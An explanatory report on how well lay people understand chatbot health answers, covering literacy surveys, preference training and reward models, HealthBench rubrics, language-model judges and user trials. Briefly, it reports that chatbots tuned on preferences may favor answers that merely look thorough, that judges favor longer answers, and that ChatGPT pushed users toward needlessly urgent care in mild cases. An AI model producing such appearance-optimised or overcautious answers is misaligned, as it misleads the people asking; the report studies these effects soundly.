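# Measuring whether AI answers are understood by the people who ask

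## What is it to understand an answer, and who is asking?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions about health, law and money for people with no training in those subjects. Most evaluations of these answers measure whether experts find them correct or users like them. Measuring comprehension means finding out what the person who asked can correctly report, infer or do after reading the answer. Health researchers have long run such tests on drug labels, leaflets and the phrases doctors use, and most of the evidence about AI answers also comes from health.

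### One answer, four properties

Suppose an adult with a headache asks a chatbot how much acetaminophen is safe to take. (The drug is called paracetamol in much of the world, and its best-known American brand is Tylenol.) The chatbot replies, "Take two 500 mg tablets every four to six hours as needed. Do not take more than 4,000 mg in 24 hours from all your medicines together."

The reply is short, fairly plain and correct. The US drug regulator, the FDA, gives 4,000 mg a day as the maximum recommended adult dose, counting every medicine a person takes. Yet two tablets every four hours, day and night, add up to twelve tablets, or 6,000 mg. The reply's second sentence rules this out, but a reader has to multiply to notice. Someone also taking a cold remedy has a further problem, because many of them contain acetaminophen.

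This example involves four properties, and an answer can have one without the others. An answer is *correct* if it agrees with the best available knowledge. It is *readable* if its words and sentences are easy, which a readability formula estimates from surface features such as sentence length and syllable count, often as a US school grade. A reader has *understood* it if a test shows that they can correctly report, infer or do what it calls for. The reader has *acted on* it only when they take the right number of tablets out of the bottle.

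The dosing example resembles a real experiment. Shone, King and colleagues (2011), in *Misunderstanding and Potential Unintended Misuse of Acetaminophen among Adolescents and Young Adults*, interviewed 266 people aged 16 to 23 in Monroe County, New York. They handed each person a Tylenol package whose directions allowed two pills at a time, four times a day. With the package in hand, 86% could name the active ingredient and 65% the number of pills in a dose. Only 21% gave the right number of doses per day, and 63% gave too many. The interviewer also asked people to lay out a day of maximum dosing, dose by dose, starting at 8 a.m. This time 53% reached the right total, 23% a lower one and 10% a higher one, and the rest did not know.

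Shone and colleagues classed about 85% of the sample as unsafe on at least one dosing measure, but they counted "don't know" as unsafe, and the question about doses per day alone put 70% of people in the unsafe group. At least 39% of the sample must have named too many doses and then laid out a day that stayed within the limit. The amount of misunderstanding the interviewers found depended a good deal on which question they asked.

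People can also misunderstand answers written in easy words. Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases*, surveyed 215 adults at the Minnesota State Fair, about two thirds of whom had a bachelor's degree or more. A quarter of the respondents misunderstood "You are to have nothing by mouth after 4 pm," though it contains no technical term and a formula that counts syllables would rate "nothing by mouth" as easy. Only 21% knew that a doctor who calls X-ray findings "impressive" is generally giving bad news.

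People's actions don't always reflect what they understood. A person may understand the limit and exceed it because the pain is bad, or stay under it for reasons unrelated to the label. In the acetaminophen study, people without health insurance were about a third as likely as the privately insured to exceed the daily maximum, though the estimate is imprecise. Shone and colleagues suggest that people with little money may be used to making medicines last. These results come from role-play, and they caution that real behavior could be safer or more dangerous than what people described to an interviewer.

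### Levels of understanding

Psychologists of reading distinguish the meaning a text expresses from the situation it describes. Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, call a reader's grasp of the expressed meaning the *textbase*. The *situation model* is the fuller picture a reader builds by combining the text with their prior knowledge and goals. Their example is a passage about the heart, in which blood passes from the upper chambers to the lower ones through valves that open in one direction, like trapdoors. A reader who has only the textbase might recite the passage and report that it concerns valves, but could not work out how the heart behaves, such as why the blood does not run back up.

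For a chatbot's answer, it helps to divide this further into five levels. *Finding* a fact means pointing to the daily limit while the reply is on the screen. *Recalling* it means giving the limit later, with the screen off. *Restating* it means putting it in one's own words, such as "eight of these a day at most, and fewer if something else I take has it in". *Inferring* means working out what the reply doesn't state, such as that a person who took two tablets at 8 a.m., noon, 4 p.m. and 8 p.m. has reached the limit and must wait until morning. *Applying* means working this out for one's own case, taking into account the cold remedy in the kitchen.

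Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next, because each requires something new. Finding a fact may only require matching the words of the question to words in the text. Recall also requires memory, but a person can recall a sentence perfectly without understanding it well enough to restate it. Inference usually requires arithmetic or background knowledge, and application requires facts about the reader that the text does not contain. The acetaminophen interviews illustrate this last gap. Most people could find the word "acetaminophen" on a package, but 64% said they had never heard of it, and a third of those had taken a product containing it within the past month. When given seven packages to sort, only 55% picked out all the ones containing acetaminophen.

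The levels are not strictly ordered, since a person with the label in hand can apply it correctly and forget it an hour later. Test scores don't always separate the levels either. *Effects of Interactivity on Recall of Health Information*, an experiment, used four questions on what the text stated and two that required inference. A statistical analysis grouped all six as measures of one underlying ability, meaning that people who did well on one kind tended to do well on the other. But with only two inference questions, the experiment could hardly have shown a separation. Other evidence points the other way. Lee, Godwin and colleagues (2024) report in *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* that two standard reading comprehension tests correlated at only 0.21 and 0.15 in their earlier studies of fairly skilled readers. A claim that people "understood" an answer therefore means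 little without a description of what they had to do to show it.

### A person's skill and a text's difficulty

The official American definition of health literacy was expanded fairly recently to include using health information. *Health Literacy in Healthy People 2030*, from the federal Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion (ODPHP), describes the change. The definition used to cover the capacity to "obtain, process, and understand" basic health information, and now covers the ability to "find, understand, and use" it in decisions and actions, for oneself and for others. ODPHP also defines organizational health literacy as the degree to which organizations equitably enable people to do these things. That definition would seem to include a company whose chatbot gives health answers, which moves part of the burden from the reader to the supplier.

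Whether a reader understands an answer depends on both the reader's literacy and the difficulty of the text and the task. A 2003 US survey included a question whose correct answer was that high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms. According to NCES, the statistics agency of the US Department of Education, 74% of adults answered it correctly. The figure was 10% among adults with the lowest level of health literacy and 94% among those at the intermediate level. Calling the material "easy" or "hard" without specifying the reader would therefore have been wrong for some adults.

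The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, builds this relation into its Survey of Adult Skills by placing tasks and people on the same scale, from 0 to 500. Because a person's score corresponds to tasks of matching difficulty, the OECD can describe in practical terms what people at each level can do.

### The people who ask

The most recent round of the survey tested people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. The averages below come from the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*.

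| Literacy level | Share of adults | What adults at this level can typically do |
|---|---|---|
| Below Level 1 | 9% | Make sense of single sentences and very short, simple paragraphs |
| Level 1 | 17% | Find clearly signposted information on one page with little to distract them |
| Level 2 | 31% | Paraphrase, and draw inferences from one piece of information or from neighboring pieces |
| Level 3 | 31% | Compare and evaluate information across long or dense texts |
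| Levels 4 and 5 | 12% | Work through long texts on unfamiliar matters, often with conditions to keep track of |

About a quarter of adults are at Level 1 or below. A chatbot's health answer can run to several paragraphs and include advice that depends on conditions, such as "if the fever lasts three days" or "unless you are pregnant". The OECD describes such conditional information as frequent in Level 4 tasks. One clear condition in a short reply is surely much easier than a Level 4 task, but several conditions in a long reply could be more than most adults can manage.

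Numbers are a separate obstacle. OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* reports that 31% of adults on average, and 37% in the United States, score at or below Level 1 in either literacy or numeracy. These adults typically struggle with simple instructions and with calculations involving whole numbers and common measures, the kind of work the acetaminophen reply requires. Many adults with a tertiary education fall short of literacy Level 3. On average 60% of them reach it, the OECD reports, compared with 12% of those who left school before finishing upper secondary education.

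Some people score low because of the language of the test. In the 2023 survey, a language barrier kept 1.7% of respondents from taking the full assessment. They gave only a short interview, and the OECD estimated their scores from their backgrounds. Nearly a third of them had education beyond secondary school and might have no difficulty with an answer in their own language.

These surveys measure general literacy. The 2003 US survey is old but still useful for health literacy, because its tasks dealt with health material. *The Health Literacy of America's Adults* (Kutner, Greenberg and colleagues, 2006) placed 53% of adults at the intermediate level, 22% at basic and 14% below basic. A typical intermediate task was to read a prescription label and work out when a person could take the medicine.

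OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in June that more than 230 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT alone, including questions about lab results, insurance and what to raise at an appointment. In January, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) had reported that more than 40 million people asked about healthcare every day, and that seven in ten health conversations in the United States took place outside clinic hours, defined as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. Most conversations would fall outside those nine hours even if people asked at a steady rate day and night. Still, someone who misreads an answer at 11 p.m. will usually have no nurse or pharmacist at hand to notice.

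The person who reads the answer may not be the patient, either. One case OpenAI publicized involved a tax professional in San Francisco who described her mother's sudden loss of vision to ChatGPT and relayed the advice to Indonesia. The advice had to stay accurate through a second retelling before anyone acted on it.

We know much less about how well chatbot users read than about how many there are. They are not a random sample of the population. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 online crowd workers, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information, and found that younger people did so somewhat more often. That small survey is a poor guide to who asks today, given the present scale of use. Young adults also score better on the OECD's tests than people aged 55 to 65, so users may read better than the average adult. But the 230 million people who ask each week almost certainly include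 a great many at Level 1 and below.

### How developers train and evaluate a chatbot

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of text. This model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. The developer then trains it on example conversations that show good replies. Usually, the developer next trains it on preference data, which record which of two answers people chose.

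To collect these records, the developer has the model produce two answers to the same question. A person picks the better one. This is often a paid rater, sometimes an ordinary user. From many such choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a single score. A common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to choices:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

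Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the predicted probability that people will choose A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 88% if A leads by two. The developer adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Then the chatbot generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the chatbot close to its earlier version, because without one it tends to produce strange text that the reward model overrates. Some developers adjust the chatbot directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, and some have another language model make the choices instead of people.

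Suppose a rater compares the acetaminophen reply with a longer one that opens warmly and lists more warnings, and picks the longer one. The training data then includes the question, the two answers and the choice. Nobody has checked whether the rater could work out how many tablets are safe in a day, and the rater may have neither a headache nor a cold remedy at home. Comprehension can still affect training indirectly. If people tend to choose answers they understand, the reward model will score such answers higher, and training will favor them. The same will happen with answers that merely look thorough if people tend to choose those.

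Developers evaluate a model's answers during training or before release to see whether the model has improved. They may use preferences again, this time to rank models against each other, or they may score answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. For health questions, OpenAI turns physicians' reviews into rubrics. Clarity is among the qualities it wants to measure, and physicians judge whether an answer is clear.

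## Who grades AI answers now?

The best-known collection of such rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It contains 5,000 simulated conversations about health, each ending with a user's message that the chatbot under test has to answer. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI simulated users and clinicians partly by generating text with models and partly by having people try to provoke bad answers.

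### How HealthBench scores an answer

The 262 physicians OpenAI recruited, who had practiced in 60 countries, wrote a rubric for each conversation. HLTH (2025) reports 48,562 criteria in total, or nearly ten per conversation. Each criterion describes something an answer might do or fail to do. It carries between −10 and +10 points, positive for desirable features and negative for harmful ones, depending on how important the physicians thought it was.

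A language model, GPT-4.1, then goes through the rubric and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the total for all the criteria met, including the negative ones, divided by the most points an answer could earn:

score = (points for criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested their own company's medical assistant this way in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*. In one example, a clinician writes that a hemophilia patient is still bleeding into a joint and that their blood pressure is dropping. The rubric awards 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. It deducts 10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help. The assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose and never said to call anyone. On these criteria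 it earned 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25. Any result below 0 counts as 0, so its score was 0.

OpenAI also sorts the criteria by the quality they assess: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, instruction following or communication quality. Communication quality comes closest to comprehension. Ravichandran and colleagues describe it as meaning that an answer should be well structured, appropriately technical and easy for the intended user to understand.

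### A prediction about the reader

A rubric for the earlier reply about acetaminophen might award 10 points for stating the daily limit, 7 for telling the user to check other medicines for acetaminophen, and 5 for vocabulary suitable for a lay user. It might deduct 6 for a schedule that could take someone over the limit. The reply states the limit in plain words, but it doesn't tell the user to check other medicines for acetaminophen, and its four-hour schedule could exceed the limit. It would score (10 + 5 − 6) / 22, or 0.41.

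A pharmacist could grade most of this rubric by reading the reply, but awarding the 5 points for vocabulary means predicting that a lay user would understand the words. HealthBench has no step in which a lay user reads the reply and shows whether that prediction was right. Real HealthBench criteria include avoiding technical jargon, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Jargon is easier to check for, but it matters only because it makes replies harder for readers to understand.

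Other evaluations rely on the same kind of prediction. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), fifteen physicians looked for faults in chatbot answers. Examples of faults included "highly technical language that a typical patient would not understand" and critical information at the very end of a long answer, where the patient would probably not see it. *Rethinking Patient Education as Multi-turn Multi-modal Interaction* (2026) uses a language model as the grader, with instructions to penalize language "that a typical patient would struggle to follow."

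*ExecRubrics* (2026) turns rubrics into computer programs. One program uses phrases in the question to estimate who is asking. "Simple terms" and "what is" suggest a lay person, while "as a nurse" and "egfr" (a measure of kidney function) suggest a professional. The program then uses readability formulas to help decide whether the answer suits that audience. But a patient might copy a number from a lab report and type "my egfr is 52, is that bad?", which matches only the professional phrases.

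Many of these predictions must be right. A physician who prefers "heart attack" to "myocardial infarction" surely helps most readers. The harder cases are phrases that seem plain to everyone in the profession, such as "nothing by mouth."

### OpenAI's physician review

In its June 2026 account, OpenAI made understanding an explicit goal, writing that progress in health means responses that are "accurate, understandable, and grounded in good judgment." It said GPT-5.5 Instant, which it had released to all ChatGPT users in May, made complex information easier to understand.

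Physicians supplied nearly all of OpenAI's evidence about its models' health answers. More than 260 of them review the example responses behind OpenAI's rubrics for accuracy, clarity, completeness, appropriate caution and usefulness. By June they had reviewed over 700,000. OpenAI also had physicians write their own answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and the internet but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with answers from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and the older models, and found that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for details it needed.

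This is good evidence that the answers are medically sound and that doctors consider them well written. The comparison may favor the models somewhat, since doctors rarely write chat-style replies. OpenAI acknowledged this limitation when it first compared physicians with models on HealthBench, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. But the account describes no test in which a lay person read an answer and then had to report what it said or use it. Even the panel's rating of "health decision helpfulness" was a physician's estimate of how much an answer would help someone else decide.

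The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* describes HealthBench Professional, one of the two evaluations OpenAI names, as covering consultations, documentation and medical research. Physicians wrote its conversations, and it doesn't concern lay users. OpenAI also uses automated monitors to check health responses in ordinary use for possible factual errors, and the share of responses with at least one flag fell by 71% in two months. The account mentions no similar measure of whether people understood the responses.

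Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, object more broadly to using expert opinion as the standard for medical AI. They compare it to a problem in medicine in the 1990s, when many trials measured surrogates, such as the concentration of a substance in the blood, instead of outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths from heart disease. They want developers to train and test models on what happened to real patients after treatment. A physician's rating of clarity is also a surrogate, but it is much easier to check because that takes some lay readers and a few questions, whereas treatment outcomes can take years to observe.

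Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, worry that HealthBench turns the habits of particular regions and doctors into a general standard. They propose tying its criteria to clinical guidelines. That could make judgments of correctness more reliable, but it wouldn't show whether a parent who asked about a fever understood the advice.

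### Language models as judges

To test whether GPT-4.1 could grade in place of physicians, OpenAI collected physicians' decisions on some of the same criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalyzed those decisions. The data contain 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, usually two for each combination of answer and criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these combinations. Agreement between two physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, and agreement between GPT-4.1 and a physician fell in the same range.

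Judged by agreement with individual physicians, a model grades about as well as another physician, and some models may grade slightly better. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that Gemma-4-31B, an open model, scored 0.698 on a measure of this agreement, where 1 is perfect. The physicians scored 0.672 against each other.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' general leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments, so the disagreements don't come mainly from a few harsh graders. Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13% where nothing was uncertain. When two physicians disagree about whether a lay user would find an answer easy, at least one of them is wrong about that user, and both may be wrong even when they agree.

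Researchers now routinely use models as judges, and scores can depend on which judge they choose. The grader in *MeditronFO* scored one model 6.4 points lower than GPT-4.1 had on the part of HealthBench whose criteria had broad support from physicians. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 mini because GPT-4.1 was slow and expensive. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that model judges often agreed moderately to strongly with experts, though agreement varied widely by task. Known biases include favoring the first answer in a pair, longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, and answers from related models. A bias toward longer answers could be a particular problem for people who lose track of a long reply.

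Developers can train AI judges to make fewer grading errors. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, trained a small model on physicians' grading decisions and raised its agreement with one group of experts from 0.78 to 0.84. But if the experts overestimate what lay people understand, a judge that copies them perfectly will too.

Developers also have little reason to suspect a problem, or to make communication the next thing they fix, because models score well on it. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) summarizes HealthBench's results as showing that models excel at communicating with patients and do worse on accuracy and completeness. The assistant that Ravichandran and colleagues tested also got its highest score, 0.75, for communication.

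### When lay people do the rating

Some evaluations have asked lay people to rate answers. In 2023, Google researchers had physicians assess answers from Med-PaLM, their early medical language model, for accuracy and possible harm. They also asked lay raters how helpful the answers were and whether they addressed what the person wanted to know. The lay raters gave their opinions of the answers but were not tested on them.

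In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had three chatbots each answer 30 questions from r/AskDocs, an online forum for medical questions. Five physicians and ten lay people rated every answer on scales from 1 to 5 without knowing which chatbot had written it, but the two groups rated different qualities.

| Chatbot | Accuracy (physicians) | Completeness (physicians) | Ease of understanding (lay) | Actionability (lay) | Trustworthiness (lay) |
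|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 3.83 | 4.36 | 3.98 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 3.65 | 3.24 | 4.03 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.49 | 2.98 | 4.20 | 3.65 | 3.83 |

Across the three chatbots, the higher the physicians rated the answers for accuracy and completeness, the harder the lay people found them to understand. The same pattern appeared within ChatGPT's 30 answers, where ease ratings had correlations of about −0.37 with accuracy and −0.38 with completeness, but not within the other two chatbots' answers. The researchers calculated 45 such correlations, so they should expect two or three to look significant by chance.

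The lay raters were also unusual, with an average age of about 25, and all were at university or had degrees. They rated how well they felt they understood the answers, and a person who misreads a dose may still find the answer very easy. The study is therefore weak evidence about comprehension, but it suggests that readers may not find an answer easy even when it is graded highly for accuracy and completeness.

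The same table supports keeping the physicians. Their accuracy ratings separated the best chatbot from the worst by 0.54 points, while the lay ratings of trustworthiness differed by only 0.15. Lay people can't reliably tell whether medical advice is correct, and they find omissions especially hard to notice. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* gave its physicians the example of a chatbot that advises a parent on a child's fever without mentioning that a feverish baby under three months old needs emergency care. A parent who doesn't already know this can't tell that it is missing. A reader who fully understands a wrong dose may also be in more danger than one who stops reading halfway through. Expert grading is therefore necessary, but it isn't enough to show that the reader understood.

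### Can experts predict what lay people will understand?

Physicians may be poor at predicting what lay readers will understand, which would be a reason to test those readers directly. People who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it, a problem psychologists call the *curse of knowledge*. In a 1999 paper on what she called the curse of expertise, Pamela Hinds asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long novices would need for a complex task. Experts made worse predictions than people with intermediate experience, and techniques meant to correct the experts' underestimates did little good. But Hinds studied predictions of time, whereas a physician judging a chatbot's answer has to predict whether a lay reader will understand it.

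The medical evidence is about patients' skills. *The Agreement between Patients’ and Healthcare Professionals’ Assessment of Patients’ Health Literacy* (Voigt-Barbarowicz and Brütt, 2020) covers seven studies that compared professionals' estimates of patients' health literacy with patients' results on a test or questionnaire. In six of the seven, professionals often overestimated it. In one study, 41% of patients had a literacy problem according to a short word-reading test, while the physicians thought 90% of patients had no problem. In another, professionals overestimated the literacy of more than half of the patients who tested as inadequate and underestimated that of a quarter of those who tested as adequate.

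Researchers often express this kind of agreement as *kappa*, which is 0 when two sets of judgments agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The review gives values of 0.03, 0.09, 0.19 and 0.43 for four of the studies. The highest comes from the seventh study, where physicians judged that 41% of patients had inadequate literacy and 35% did according to the test. So physicians can judge literacy reasonably well in at least some clinics.

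Other studies differ on whether professionals overestimate or underestimate patients. In *A cross-sectional analysis of health literacy*, family doctors rated patients lower than the patients rated themselves in 39% of cases, higher in 23% and the same in 38%. In *Patients' Health Literacy in Rehabilitation*, physicians and physiotherapists rated patients higher than the patients rated themselves on understanding health information well enough to know what to do. Both studies relied on patients' self-ratings, which may also be wrong. Studies often, but not always, find that professionals overestimate patients, and they more consistently find poor agreement between professionals' and patients' ratings.

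Most of the physicians interviewed for *Greek medical professionals approaches and understanding of health literacy* admitted that they might have misjudged a patient's health literacy, and overestimating it was a common mistake. "Many people can be very good at hiding whether they understand or not," an obstetrician-gynecologist told the interviewers. A physician who grades a chatbot's reply to a simulated user can't see a puzzled face or ask a question, as a physician in a clinic can.

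The grader's task may be easier in another way, however. A physician estimating a patient's literacy has to judge an individual, often after a short meeting, while a grader deciding whether a reply is clear enough for lay users only needs a fair idea of what most of them know, and can take time over the wording. People might therefore be good at grading replies even if they are bad at estimating a patient's literacy. None of these studies tested this directly, which would mean showing physicians the acetaminophen reply, asking what share of lay readers could work out a safe day's dosing from it, and then giving those readers the problem.

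## How often does correct advice fail to reach the person who asked?

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a group led from the University of Oxford (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gave lay people a medical problem and a chatbot, then recorded what they decided to do. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024, and each participant played the patient in up to two of ten written scenarios. They also had the chatbots answer the same questions with no person involved, to compare what a chatbot achieved alone with what people achieved using it.

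### What the participants had to do

Three doctors wrote the scenarios around common conditions and revised them until all three agreed on the best course of action. In one scenario that Bean and colleagues describe, a 20-year-old student at the cinema with friends suddenly gets a very severe headache. Every scenario also included irrelevant details of the patient's daily life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered, as they would at home.

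Participants then answered two questions. The first was which service they needed: self-care, a routine appointment with a family doctor, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. An answer was correct only if it matched the three doctors' choice. For the second, participants named all the medical conditions they considered relevant to their decision. Four more doctors had listed plausible conditions for each scenario without knowing the intended answers, and the researchers combined the lists. A participant who named any condition on the combined list was correct, even if their other guesses were wrong.

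Three groups each used a different chatbot, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers.

When tested alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of their final answers and chose the right course of action in under 44.2%.

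The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users named one, then about 47% of the control group did. The control group also more often named conditions that the doctors had marked as dangerous. One possible reason is that health websites organize their pages by condition, while a chatbot can give a paragraph of advice without naming any.

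The four groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action. They were right 43% of the time overall, compared with 20% for guessing, and all four tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. So the chatbots did not measurably improve or worsen people's decisions about where to go for help.

The models' exam scores did not predict this. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models mostly reached the human pass mark of 60%. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Language models simulating patients also predicted the human results poorly.

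### Where the information was lost

The researchers also searched every conversation for the conditions the chatbot had mentioned. This added a measurement between the model's performance alone and the user's final answer.

| Share naming at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot, in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
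| User, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Averaged over the three models, the chatbot named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full scenario and about 69% of the time in conversation with a user. Users named one in less than 35% of their answers. About 26 percentage points were therefore lost because the chatbot never named a relevant condition in the conversation, and at least 34 more were lost between the chatbot's replies and the user's answer.

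The student with the headache shows how each loss might happen. If he types "bad headache, what should I do?" without saying it came on suddenly, the chatbot may suggest only migraine and tension headache, which is a loss on the way in. If he mentions the sudden onset, the chatbot may add subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), but he may still write "migraine" as his answer, which is a loss on the way out.

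To see what had gone wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, some because the chatbot asked and some unprompted, but the other nine never did. Those nine make up 30% of the transcripts, which is close to the 26 points lost as information passed from user to chatbot, although 30 transcripts are too few to conclude much from the similarity.

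Chatbots also caused some of this loss. Some focused on one term in a message, such as "Saudi Arabia," that had little to do with the problem. Two started with correct suggestions and added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. Two users described a subarachnoid hemorrhage in very similar words. A chatbot told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Several users also narrowed the replies by asking mainly closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. When the researchers tested the models alone, they asked directly for relevant conditions, whereas a user who asks only where to go for care may get a sensible reply that names no condition. This difference in the question could explain part of the apparent drop in how often the models named relevant conditions to users.

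The loss between the chatbot's replies and the user's final answer was larger. Users named a relevant condition in at most about half of the conversations in which one came up, assuming that everyone who named one had learned it from the chatbot. The true proportion is probably lower, since some users must have recognized the condition themselves.

### How much of the loss on the way out was misunderstanding?

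These users had a difficult choice because the chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' lists. That is about two wrong suggestions for every right one. The results therefore don't show that at least half of the users failed to understand what the chatbot told them.

Users named 1.33 conditions on average in their final answers, and 38.7% of those conditions were correct. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time. Users were evidently poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones, but doing so takes medical knowledge as well as comprehension. The student could understand that the chatbot had mentioned migraine, tension headache and bleeding around the brain, and still choose the wrong one.

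Trust also affected what people took from the conversations. Two participants seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident." Another apparently held back information to check the chatbot's suggestions against it. Someone who rejects a suggestion after such a check has still understood it. Some participants may also have forgotten what the chatbot suggested, because a name like "subarachnoid hemorrhage" is hard to remember. Misspellings probably had little effect on the scores, since the scoring software tolerated small errors and agreed closely with human scoring on a sample of 200 answers.

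The score could also overstate comprehension. A participant could copy "subarachnoid hemorrhage" into the answer box and be counted as correct without knowing what it was or why it was urgent. In their second question, the researchers asked only which conditions the participant considered relevant. To separate understanding from agreement, they would also have had to ask what the chatbot had said.

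The results for courses of action are harder still to interpret, because the researchers extracted conditions from the conversations but not the service each chatbot recommended. Nobody can tell how much of the shortfall arose before the chatbot gave its advice and how much arose after. The models were also much less reliable here. Llama 3 alone chose the right service only 48.8% of the time, so someone who understood its advice and followed it exactly would have gone to the wrong place about half the time. Its users did not do significantly worse than the model did alone.

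### A symptom checker helped where ChatGPT did not

Symptom checkers, which predate chatbots, are apps that ask about symptoms, list possible causes and recommend a level of care. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared one of them, Ada, with ChatGPT in March 2024.

In one study, 600 people in Germany each read one of 27 case descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and self-care, then read advice from Ada or ChatGPT and chose again. The share of correct choices rose from 53.2% to 64.5% among people who read Ada's advice. Among those who read ChatGPT's, it was 54.8% before and 54.2% after.

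The researchers entered the cases into both systems themselves, pasting the full text into ChatGPT and answering Ada's questions, so participants could not leave out a symptom. ChatGPT still did not improve participants' choices. Better questions from the chatbot or fuller descriptions from the user would not have been enough in this trial.

Ada and ChatGPT had opposite effects on cases that people could safely treat at home. Correct choices in these cases rose from 13.1% to 36.9% with Ada and fell from 16.3% to 8.1% with ChatGPT. Most people who changed their minds after reading ChatGPT's advice moved toward more urgent care. If ChatGPT tended to recommend a doctor in mild cases, people could have understood its advice, followed it and still made the wrong choice.

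The format of the advice may have mattered too. Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people as they used one of the systems. Some felt overwhelmed by the amount of information, and others found that the advice contradicted what they already believed. Both led people to choose more urgent care. One ChatGPT user was fairly sure a case was not urgent but became confused when the chatbot listed the worst diagnoses first. Ada included frequencies with its suggestions, such as 4 in 100 people, and interviewees found these helpful.

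Bean and colleagues' participants faced a similar problem, with several possible conditions and no good way to choose among them. Both trials suggest that chatbots could help by giving the likelihood of each condition and ending with one clear recommendation, but neither trial tested this. Ada and ChatGPT gave different medical advice and also presented it differently, and the researchers had picked Ada because it was among the best symptom checkers in earlier tests. Ada had solved 19 of the 27 cases. A test of format would need to present the same advice in both styles.

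*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of decisions about whether and where to seek care. Symptom checkers were right between 11.5% and 90.0% of the time, depending on the app and the study. Language models were right 57.8% to 76.0% of the time, and lay people without help 47.3% to 62.4%. Because these ranges overlap, some chatbots could improve people's decisions only modestly, even if everyone followed their advice.

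### Played symptoms and real ones

Participants in both trials read about symptoms they didn't have. This could have made the task easier than real life, because the written scenarios had already picked out and described the symptoms. A person at home has to notice that a calf is swollen before typing anything. But real patients can check how they feel when a chatbot asks, and they have more reason to read the reply carefully than the participants did. Bean and colleagues paid their participants £2.25. Kopka's participants earned €0.53 for about four minutes, plus six cents if their final choice was correct.

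*More than Decision Support* (2026), a diary study of patients who used chatbots over time, includes a case in which advice reached the patient. Two chatbots told a woman with an ear problem that it was serious and that she needed a doctor to look inside her ear, and she went to the hospital at once. One case can't show how often this happens, but she received the same specific instruction twice, whereas participants in Bean and colleagues' study often had to choose among several possibilities.

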